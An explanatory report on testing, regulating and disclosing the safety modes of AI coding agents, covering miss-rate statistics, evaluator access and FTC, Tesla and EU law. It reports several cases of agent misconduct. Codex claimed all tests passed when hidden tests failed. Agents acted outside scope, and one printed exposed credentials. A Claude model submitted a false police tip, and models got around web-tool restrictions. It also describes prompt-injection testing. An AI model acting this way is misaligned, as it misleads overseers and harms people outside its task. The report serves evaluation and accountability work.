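Release notes show when a claim changed. According to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026), Claude Code 2.1.160 began asking the user before writing certain files that can run code, such as shell startup files and the settings of some build tools. It asks even in the mode that accepts edits automatically, but not when the user bypasses permissions. A month earlier, Anthropic's bug-bounty policy had said it was not a vulnerability if an edit in the auto-accept mode led other software to run the changed file. A user who learned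 the mode's limits in May would have had outdated information by June.

Users can't rule out a security flaw just because the release notes don't mention one. The same weekly summary covers version 2.1.163 but doesn't mention that this version fixed a serious sandbox flaw, which became public on 29 June. Vendors have a good reason to delay disclosing a flaw until most users have updated.

Users can search an issue tracker for the mode's name and the version number. One report that gives the version, model and settings can establish that a failure is possible, and the vendor's reply may explain how the limit works. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that the mode works, especially if few people use it.

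### What makes a test informative

A good test starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. Before testing a rules file against a fixed filter, Dhuri published nine hypotheses and the code for judging them. Each hypothesis could be judged supported, refuted or inconclusive. A verdict required at least 20 runs, which kept Dhuri from presenting a small difference as a success for the rules file.

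Testers should run the agent in an environment that contains nothing they need to keep. Yang and colleagues ran every task in a fresh container, an isolated environment that they could discard afterwards. Dhuri's container could reach only the model vendor's service and a mock service built for the test, and the tokens planted for the agents to find were fake. Even so, the test software accidentally exposed real keys for four AI services to the agents, and one agent printed all four. None of the agents used another vendor's key, but testers should assume that an agent will find any credential it can access.

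The isolated environment also has to hide the experiment from the agent, which may behave differently than it would in real work if it can tell it is being tested. In three of Dhuri's runs, OpenCode listed the programs running in the container and saw some details of the test set-up.

Testers need to record the model as well as the product version, because the same version can run different models. Dhuri meant to use a particular model in Codex but left its name out of the command, so Codex used its default, as its session files showed. For OpenCode, Dhuri requested DeepSeek's chat model by a general name, and no record shows which model that name referred to on the day of the test.

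The tester also has to decide what counts as a failure before seeing the results. Otherwise, they may assume a deletion was probably fine because the reviewer approved it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, each task had a set of things the agent was allowed to change. An action was out of scope if any of its targets fell outside that set, whatever the reviewer had decided.

Finally, the evidence should come from records the agent can't alter. Yang and colleagues put a logging layer between each agent and its reviewer. Dhuri used the mock service's request log, the changed files and tests hidden from the agents. The agents' own reports would have been misleading. In 11 of the 36 steps that Codex completed with the rules file, it reported that the task was done and all tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Codex was referring to tests it had written itself, which did pass.

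Even a test with all these features cannot show whether a limit works if the agent never tries anything forbidden, as happened when Yang and colleagues reran their tasks with clear rules in the requests. A report of a clean result should therefore include how many forbidden actions the agent attempted.

A user could test a plan-only mode the same way, using the tests/legacy example. They would put a copy of the project in a container with no real credentials, note the version, model and settings, and write down in advance that any change outside the plan file counts as a failure. They would then ask for a plan to clear out the old test files, and compare the copy with the original from outside the container. If tests/legacy was gone and none of the vendor's stated exceptions applied, the claim would be false for that version. If nothing outside the plan file had changed, the user would have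 one passing result, which proves much less than a failure would.

### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose that a safety mode fails on a share *p* of attempts, and that the attempts are independent, so one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

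For large *n*, this bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20.

| Attempts with no failures | Upper bound, exact | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 72 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
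| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 720 | 0.42% | 0.42% |

If an agent changes nothing in ten planning sessions, its user still can't rule out a failure rate of one in four, even if those sessions were as varied as the user's future work.

Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each Claude model in auto mode, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.4% for each model. But the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. A model that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again, so repeats add less information than new scenarios would. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the bound rises to about 4%.

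The best figure is probably between these two, because repeats sometimes give different results, as they did when Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same actions to Claude Code's reviewer. Combining the three Claude models' attempts, for a total of 2,160, would not help much, because all three models faced the same 72 scenarios.

Neither bound applies to other kinds of attack. According to Anthropic, Trajectory Labs had optimised these attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not included in the results. Attacks developed against the current models might succeed more often. The agents also used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test did not measure the safeguards in Anthropic's own browser extension.

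The formula is less useful for fixed rules. If a deny rule blocks a command once, it should block the same command every time, so repeating the test would add almost nothing. A tester would learn more by trying different commands that the vendor says the rule covers.

### Why do tests of the same product disagree?

Published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%. The tests measured different things, and the reviewer changed between some of them.

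How often the agent proposes an out-of-scope action depends a lot on how clearly the user's request identifies what it may touch. Yang and colleagues divided their 128 tasks into four groups of 32 that differed in this respect. The table shows the share of requests in each group that led to such a proposal.

| How the request identified the target | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
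| By name | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| By one ticket number | 6% | 44% | 22% |
| By a range of tickets | 38% | 63% | 34% |
| By a range of tickets, without the word "my" | 31% | 75% | 31% |

A tester could truthfully report that Codex never went out of scope when every request named the target, or that it did so three times in four when all the requests were of the vaguest kind. Ordinary tasks are a better guide to everyday use, but they produce so few dangerous actions that the miss rate is imprecise. Deliberately ambiguous tasks produce plenty of dangerous actions, but nobody knows how common such requests are in real work.

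The result of a test also depends on what testers count. By the measure registered in advance, Dhuri's agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs without the filter (7%). But in the 45 of those runs that involved the mock service, a forbidden request reached the service in 7 (16%). The service refused three of the seven. The second figure is more useful for judging the agent's behaviour, though the first may be better for judging damage. Ji and colleagues' miss rate for auto mode similarly depends on whether it includes file edits that never reached the reviewer.

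People can also disagree about what the user authorised. Under Dhuri's rules file, agents had to do exactly what each task specified, but also had to require a special key on any request that someone might send twice, so that it would take effect only once. On some tasks these rules conflicted, and three agents followed the task while Codex followed the rule about keys. Dhuri's hidden tests counted following the task as correct, so Codex lost about a third of its score. Dhuri accepts that Codex's reading was defensible, and a tester who shared it would have marked down the other three agents instead.

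Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a miss rate explain how they labelled the actions, what limits the requests contained and what the reviewer could see. Other tests suggest a few more questions for any published rate:

- Which product version, agent model and reviewer model did the testers use, and when?
- Who ran the test, who paid for it, and could the vendor change or withhold the results?
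- Did the user's request state the limits that the testers applied?
- Who decided which actions were authorised, and did they decide before seeing the results?
- Does the rate include actions that never reached the safety mode?
- What could the reviewer see?
- How many different scenarios were there, and how often did the testers repeat each one?
- What was the false-block rate on the same tasks?

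Anthropic's announcement that auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands leaves several of these questions open, including how many different commands the test used.

### Why a result expires

Anthropic updated Claude Code from version 2.1.158 to 2.1.165 in the first five days of June. Trajectory Labs' result for Codex may have been out of date before Anthropic published it, because OpenAI had just released a new version of Auto-review.

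Vendors can also change a product without a new version number. Claude Code's filter for prompt injection in the material it reads runs on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could change the filter without users installing anything. The model can change as well. Dhuri requested one model in Gemini CLI, but its records list two models in 62 steps.

An update that improves a reviewer overall may still make it worse on some cases. In Apollo Research's retest, the strengthened auto mode missed a few attacks it had caught before. A tester checking whether an earlier result still holds should therefore rerun the cases the product passed as well as those it failed.

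Since version 2.1.163, organisations have been able to set a minimum and maximum version of Claude Code, and a copy outside that range won't start. An organisation can therefore test one version and keep all its developers on it, but they will miss later fixes. For example, an organisation that stayed on version 2.1.205 because it did well in the Trajectory Labs test would have missed the fix in 2.1.212 to how plan mode handles shell commands.

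### What access do outside testers have?

Anyone with an account can test a product as the vendor ships it to customers. Yang and colleagues did this, as did Dhuri. Without access to the vendors' logs, they couldn't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. Testers should read the product's terms of service first, because a vendor may close an account that breaks them. They can also check any bug-bounty policy for the kinds of testing the vendor invites.

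Vendors also pay for tests or give evaluators special access. This can produce evidence that outsiders couldn't get, but the vendor may control what the public sees. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, which Trajectory Labs tested in Codex the following month. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Trajectory Labs kept its scenarios secret from Anthropic before the test, so Anthropic couldn't prepare for them, but Anthropic announced the results itself.

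In October and November, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, which includes not holding equity in the company they evaluate.

The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access") that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of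 model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. None of these examples would obviously stop METR from publishing how often auto mode fails.

Redactions can still leave readers with little to check. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and explain that the redactions affected the supporting evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement for much of the reasoning.

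OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the agreements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026).

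| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the monitoring of models | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
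| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks without payment; OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

Some of these arrangements are much more independent than others. Transluce refuses payment and will report which of its access requests OpenAI turned down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much more like contract work. He welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce also writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

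None of the announced assessments covers a safety mode in a product that customers use. OpenAI says its first assessments concern models "during training and internal use". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September proposal from the research organisation GovAI, comes closer. It recommends that evaluators examine agents' security controls and permissions, but these are also agents inside the AI companies.

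Some overlap is still possible because the companies use their own products. Auto mode is the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's staff use Auto-review. An evaluator who examined how either company controls its internal agents might learn a lot about the reviewers that customers rely on.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo designed this method for the risk that models covertly work against their developers, but it would also suit safety modes well. Anthropic's statement that Claude Code "blocks edits until you approve a plan" is already specific enough to test this way. An evaluator with access to the company's logs could look for edits that ran before approval and count how many planning sessions had no such edits.

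## What can regulators do about a false or untested claim?

Regulators in the United States and the European Union can order a vendor to stop making a false claim about a safety mode. They can also act against a claim the vendor has no evidence for, even if it might be true. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on an AI agent's safety mode yet, so the best guide is how they have treated similar claims about other products.

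### What counts as deception in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) must show that a company said, left out or did something likely to mislead customers who act reasonably. It must also show that the point is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it also treats claims that significantly involve safety as material. It doesn't have to find a customer who was actually deceived, so it could act on a false promise about plan mode before anyone had lost a file.

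A company can also break the law by making a claim it never checked. The FTC (1984) requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before they make it. A company that says tests support its claim must have those tests. Otherwise, the evidence it needs depends on factors such as the consequences of a false claim, the cost of testing and what experts consider reasonable. Testing afterwards doesn't undo the violation, although the FTC may decide not to pursue a claim that turns out to be true.

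The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* calls for a higher standard of evidence for claims about a product's safety features, namely "competent and reliable scientific evidence". It is unclear whether the FTC would treat a software setting that protects files as a safety feature.

The evidence rule would help most with claims that outsiders can't easily test. An independent tester would need a large comparison to refute Cursor's description of Auto-review as the "safest useful setup for most people", but the FTC could ask what evidence Cursor had when it published that description. Cursor might produce unpublished tests or reply that the description is an opinion. The FTC generally doesn't act against honest opinions or exaggerations that customers don't take seriously, but someone choosing a setting for an agent could well take this claim seriously.

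The FTC makes these requests privately and rarely announces an investigation before it ends, so one about a safety mode could already be under way.

### Zoom and Workado

In 2020 the FTC accused the videoconferencing company Zoom of misleading its users about security. The table is based on the FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020).

| What Zoom told users | What the FTC alleged |
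|---|---|
| They could secure all meetings with end-to-end encryption, which only the participants can decrypt | Zoom's servers kept keys that could give Zoom access to meetings |
| Encryption used a 256-bit key | The key was 128-bit, which is easier to crack |
| Recordings went into secure cloud storage once a meeting ended | Recordings stayed unencrypted on Zoom's servers for up to 60 days |
| A Mac update fixed minor bugs | The update also installed a hidden web server that got around a prompt in Apple's Safari browser |

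Advertising a mode as "read-only" when it writes files without permission would resemble the encryption claims, because both terms have a fairly settled technical meaning and a tester can check whether the product fits it.

The Mac update is also relevant to agents because Zoom's web server bypassed an approval prompt that Safari had started showing before a link could open another program. The FTC called this unfair because Zoom did not give users adequate notice or add another protection. An AI vendor that removed one of its own prompts and described the update as bug fixes might face a similar complaint, though overriding another company's safeguard is arguably worse.

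Zoom settled with the FTC under an order that bans it from misrepresenting its security and requires it to run a security programme. An independent assessor must examine the programme every two years for 20 years. The FTC (2021) approved the final order by three votes to two.

Zoom paid nothing under the settlement. Commissioner Rohit Chopra, who voted against it, objected that it did not help affected users, including small businesses that had relied on Zoom's promises. The majority replied that winning more relief would probably have required long litigation, and that the order would let the FTC seek significant penalties if Zoom violated it. The FTC brought the case even though most of Zoom's paying customers were small businesses. This is relevant to coding agents because most of the known victims of deleted data were using the agents for work.

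The FTC's case *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) challenged Workado's claim that its AI-text detector was more than 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or adjusted to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing material. On non-academic AI-generated text, the model's accuracy was about 53%.

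Vendors of automatic reviewers could make the same mistake. Auto mode caught 89% of clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, but Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions when Yang and colleagues tested it on vague requests. Anthropic is in a much better position than Workado because it published the 89% figure with a description of the test. But if it presented that figure as the reviewer's general accuracy, it would be applying a result from one kind of work to another.

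Workado also settled, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0. The order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, to keep that evidence, and to email eligible customers about the settlement. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence no later than a day after making a claim.

### When the name promises too much

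The closest precedent for a misleading feature name comes from cars. Tesla sold driver-assistance features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although a person had to supervise the car. From May 2021, its marketing also described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". On 16 December 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's conclusion that both names were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

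Electrek, a car news site that is very critical of Tesla, quotes the judge in *FSD false advertising case* as calling the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". She did not consider "Autopilot" plainly false. Tesla had long compared it to the autopilot in an aircraft, which still needs a pilot. But she still found the name misleading, because a reasonable person could believe a car on Autopilot didn't need their constant attention.

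The name "Sandbox" could mislead users in the same way as "Autopilot". Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands, so the name isn't false, but a reasonable user could think it also covers the agent's file tools. "Read-only" is more like "Full Self-Driving", because the name is false if the mode changes files without permission.

Tesla's lawyers pointed to numerous disclosures that drivers had to supervise the car, but the judge refused to dismiss the California DMV's false-advertising case before the DMV had presented its evidence, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). After losing, Tesla complained in a post quoted in Dataconomy's *Tesla is given 60 days to fix deceptive Autopilot marketing* (2025) that "not one single customer came forward" with a problem. The judge had already said that the DMV may "act affirmatively to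 prevent deceptive advertising" whether or not anyone was deceived or hurt, according to Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming news site.

She proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing. Tesla had already renamed the other feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It avoided both suspensions. Customers received no money because the case had not established a measurable financial loss.

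Tesla complied but also sued the DMV that month to reverse the decision. Tesla argued that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they did not make the car autonomous (Petrow-Cohen, 2026, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*). It also says the DMV never proved customers were confused. But Tesla's own poll, presented in the DMV case, had found about a third of buyers at least partly confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* (2026).

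Customers have had more trouble bringing a case than the DMV has. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled on 16 October 2026 that California buyers could not sue Tesla as a class, because they couldn't show that all of them had seen the disputed statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was false. Users of coding agents would probably face the same obstacle, since vendors spread their claims across announcements, documentation and settings pages. A promise on the screen where everyone selects the mode would be easier to use in court.

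The DMV case also took more than four years from the start of the investigation to the decision. An equally slow case about a safety mode would end long after the vendor had changed the wording, and probably the product.

### State consumer law

The DMV had unusual power over Tesla because it could stop the company from selling cars. AI vendors don't need a comparable licence, so a state would normally have to rely on general consumer law, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the remedies the state can seek under that law, including court orders, repayment of money and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation. For a product with hundreds of thousands of users, the penalties could add up quickly, depending on how a court counts violations.

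California sued OpenAI under this law on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" when experimenting. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about its monitoring and sandboxes.

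These sandboxes are for OpenAI's own research, not a safety mode that customers can turn on, and the court has not ruled on the allegations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it takes the problem seriously and that the state is singling it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. But if the state wins its claim about the assurances, it could use much the same argument against a vendor whose product sandbox is weaker than advertised.

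### Advertising rules in the European Union

The EU's closest equivalent to section 5 is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC). A claim breaks this law if it is likely to affect the average consumer's decision and is either false or likely to deceive them despite being factually correct. Hiding important information can also break the law. Authorities can require the vendor to prove a factual claim, and may treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing or inadequate.

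But the directive protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. It covers someone who pays for a coding agent to build a hobby website, but not a developer who buys the same subscription for work.

A separate directive (2006/114/EC) covers misleading advertising to businesses. It also requires comparisons with a competitor to be objective and cover features that others can verify. Anthropic's comparison of its models with OpenAI's Codex would probably fall under this comparison rule if Anthropic used it to advertise in the EU. Its comparison of auto mode with an average user would not fall under the rule, because users aren't competitors, but the ban on misleading advertising would still apply.

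### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act concerns a product's security, regardless of what the vendor advertises. According to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Act covers software and hardware that connect to another device or network, which should include a coding agent installed on a laptop. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027.

One of those future duties comes close to describing a safety mode. If a product's risk assessment makes it relevant, the manufacturer will have to protect data, programs and settings from changes the user hasn't authorised. Products will also need secure default settings. Fines for breaking these requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the law is mostly about attackers, and it is unclear whether a regulator would apply this duty to an automatic reviewer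 that misunderstands what the user wanted.

The reporting duties have been in force since 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. They cover vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* says the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix being available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) says the duty also covers products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports.

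These reports go to government cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so users won't necessarily learn anything from them. They also won't cover many failures of safety modes. If an agent deleted tests/legacy because its reviewer misjudged the command, nobody would have exploited a vulnerability, and one lost folder would probably not count as a severe incident. Even the security flaws in Claude Code that Anthropic has published might not qualify for reporting unless attackers had used them.

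### Compensation for lost data

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for data destroyed or corrupted by a defect, without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. A court deciding whether the software was defective must consider how the manufacturer presented it. If a mode advertised as read-only deleted someone's files, the advertising would therefore help that person's claim.

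Most of the known victims would get no compensation, because the directive covers only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately. PocketOS could not have claimed for its database, and a freelance developer could not claim for a client's code. Someone whose agent deleted family photographs could claim the cost of restoring them, unless a backup let them do so for free.

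A business would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on national liability law. The vendor's terms may limit what the business can recover, whereas a vendor can't use its terms to avoid liability under the directive.

The EU's AI Act is unlikely to fill this gap. A coding agent is an AI system under the Act, but the strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the control of critical infrastructure. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include writing code or managing files. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but those duties apply to the model and don't determine whether a product's plan mode has to block edits.

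### Three claims a regulator might test

The table applies these rules to three claims of the kinds that vendors make.

| Claim | What a regulator would probably have to show | The vendor's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Read-only" | The agent changed something in a version and with settings that the claim covers | The user approved the edit or changed a setting |
| "Blocks destructive actions" | Reasonable readers expect the mode to block nearly all of them, and it doesn't | The documentation warns that the reviewer makes mistakes |
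| "Safer than a typical user" | The vendor had no adequate comparison with users when it made the claim | Its own tests support the claim |

"Read-only" is the easiest claim to disprove, but a single bug would make a weak case if the vendor fixed it promptly. The case would be much stronger if the vendor knew about the limitation and kept making the promise. Public replies from staff, such as those from Cursor about Plan mode, could help prove this.

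Exceptions can also complicate a "read-only" claim. In Codex's read-only mode, for example, either the user or a second model, Auto-review, can approve edits. Many developers would accept an exception for edits they had approved themselves, but a regulator might need a survey to learn whether they also expect a second model to be able to approve edits.

A dispute over "blocks destructive actions" would mostly be about what readers take "blocks" to mean. Anthropic's October statement that "risky ones are blocked" appeared above an article that reported that some were missed. Under FTC policy, accurate text might not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Anthropic could respond that developers know no filter is perfect. That argument is decent for Claude Code but weaker for the other Claude apps, whose users may know little about software.

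Anthropic is in a stronger position on its "safer than a typical user" claim. It ran its experiment with hired testers before making the comparison, which probably gives it a reasonable basis for a claim about clearly dangerous commands in Claude Code. It has less support for its broader claim about "every measure we tested". The FTC could ask for the comparisons Anthropic didn't publish and for any evidence it had about apps the experiment didn't cover.

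### What vendors could say in their defence

A vendor would usually first argue that it had documented the limitation. Whether this works depends largely on where users would see the warning. The FTC accepts clear disclosures but says that fine print may not correct a misleading claim. A warning beside the button that turns on auto mode should therefore count for more than the same words several pages into the documentation. Tesla's experience suggests that even repeated warnings may not be enough if the product's name contradicts them.

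The vendor could defend itself in many individual cases by pointing to the user's settings. If a session had bypassed permission checks, a deletion would not show whether the checks worked. Public accounts often leave out the settings, but a regulator can demand the vendor's records. The defence is weaker when one setting undoes another without making this clear. A Claude Code user in plan mode might not realise that having bypass permissions available removes the block on edits, and a regulator could treat a hard-to-find warning as a misleading omission.

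Contract terms would protect a company less against a regulator than against a customer. The FTC says standard disclaimers may not correct an otherwise deceptive message. Google's general security warning about Antigravity would therefore not automatically excuse a false promise that the agent would never run commands on its own.

Finally, vendors could argue that their customers are professionals who should understand the risks. The FTC judges a claim by its effect on a reasonable member of the intended audience, and a programmer is more likely than most people to know what a sandbox doesn't restrict. But vendors now also sell agents to people who can't program. In the Zoom case, Chopra pointed out that many small businesses have no security staff and so must rely on what the vendor tells them.

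## What should vendors disclose?

At a minimum, vendors should publish what enforces each safety mode, what it doesn't cover, and which failures they know about. If a mode relies on an automatic reviewer, they should also publish how often the reviewer misses actions it should block and blocks actions it should allow. Most vendors publish far less than this.

### What vendors publish now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had made public about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. It covers general-purpose agents, including Claude Code and Codex, but leaves out narrower coding tools such as GitHub Copilot.

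| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| System card for the agent itself | 4 |
| No internal safety results published | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| Sandbox or virtual machine documented | 9 |
| Bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure programme | 18 |
| Known incidents or reported security concerns | 8 |

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a system for safety. The four agents with their own cards are ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes one of the index's authors as saying that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model and publish little or nothing about the agent built on it. Users can't learn from a model's card whether a plan-only mode blocks edits, because any blocking happens in the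 harness.

The number of agents with known incidents is less certain, since the university's article gives five and the paper names eight. A product may also have no published incidents because its vendor doesn't publish them.

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues recorded whether information existed, but did not judge whether it was adequate or test the agents. Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight of the index's safety categories, yet Anthropic has not said how many different commands it used in its experiment with 1,053 testers. The index also predates auto mode, and its website still showed the 2025 edition in June 2026.

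### Six useful disclosures

Staufer and colleagues want developers to publish system cards for their agents and to document sandboxes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what vendors should record and report when an agent causes harm. Vendors already make some other useful disclosures, though not consistently. The table applies six of them to the deletion of tests/legacy.

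| Disclosure | Question it would answer | Proposal or partial example |
|---|---|---|
| Where the limit is enforced | If the model tries to delete the folder, will anything stop it? | Staufer and colleagues on sandboxes; Anthropic's statement that Claude Code itself enforces permission rules |
| What the limit does not cover | Does deletion protection include folders inside the project? | Anthropic's list of protected locations |
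| Miss and false-block rates, with test set and version | How often does the reviewer wrongly allow such a deletion? | Anthropic's March results; Yang and colleagues' advice on reporting rates |
| Known failures, beside the feature's description | Has this mode let agents delete other users' files? | Google's page of known Antigravity issues |
| Notice of a new default or reviewer | Is last month's answer still right? | Anthropic's announcements of new defaults |
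| Incident reports | What happened to other users, and with which settings? | Ezell and colleagues |

Vendors would fill the largest gap in disclosure by telling users when they replace the model behind an automatic reviewer. Users can see when the default mode changes, but a vendor could make this replacement without changing anything on the screen.

### What three disclosures told users

Anthropic's disclosure about auto mode is the best of the three examples here. Anthropic published a 17% miss rate, described the test set, named the reviewing model, explained the most common mistake and warned careful users that auto mode might not suit them. A built-in command prints the reviewer's default rules, so users can read the policy as well as the results.

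Anthropic left out the margin of error, which is wide for 52 actions, and did not promise to repeat the test when the reviewer changed. It said it would expand the test set, but the results it published in August came from different tests, so readers can't tell whether the 17% has improved. In the same post, Anthropic also described several incidents from its internal log of agent misbehavior but did not say how many the log contains.

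The second example concerns Anthropic's own use of its models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four types of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or fee, and using link shorteners to avoid limits on a web tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

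Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder after Anthropic asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic acknowledged that they "did not rule out form submissions". This admission is useful because it shows that the limit was advisory and had a gap.

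Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip. The model sent it on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found that their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. A rule requiring prompt disclosure would have shortened only the nine days between Anthropic finding the tip and telling the police.

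Anthropic did not name the organisations involved and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but the missing details make the cases harder to check. Outsiders could confirm the false tip because the police made their own statement. The four categories describe what the model did, but a Claude Code user would also want to know which safety modes were on and whether those modes should have stopped it.

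Cursor's handling of plan-mode failures is the weakest example. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, staff called the problem "a known issue" and later wrote that the team knew the mode "doesn't reliably follow its read-only limits", especially in long conversations. They had no date for a fix. The warning was frank and useful, but Cursor gave it in reply to one user's bug report, where someone who had read only Cursor's description of the mode would have had no reason to look. Copying those two sentences into the description would have taken almost no effort.

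### Should a failed safety mode get a CVE number?

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that gives each known security flaw its own number, so that researchers, vendors and customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. The research organisation MITRE runs the programme and the US cybersecurity agency CISA is its only sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. Speakers at a July forum summarised by the CVE Program (2026) stressed that a number identifies a flaw but doesn't show how urgent it is.

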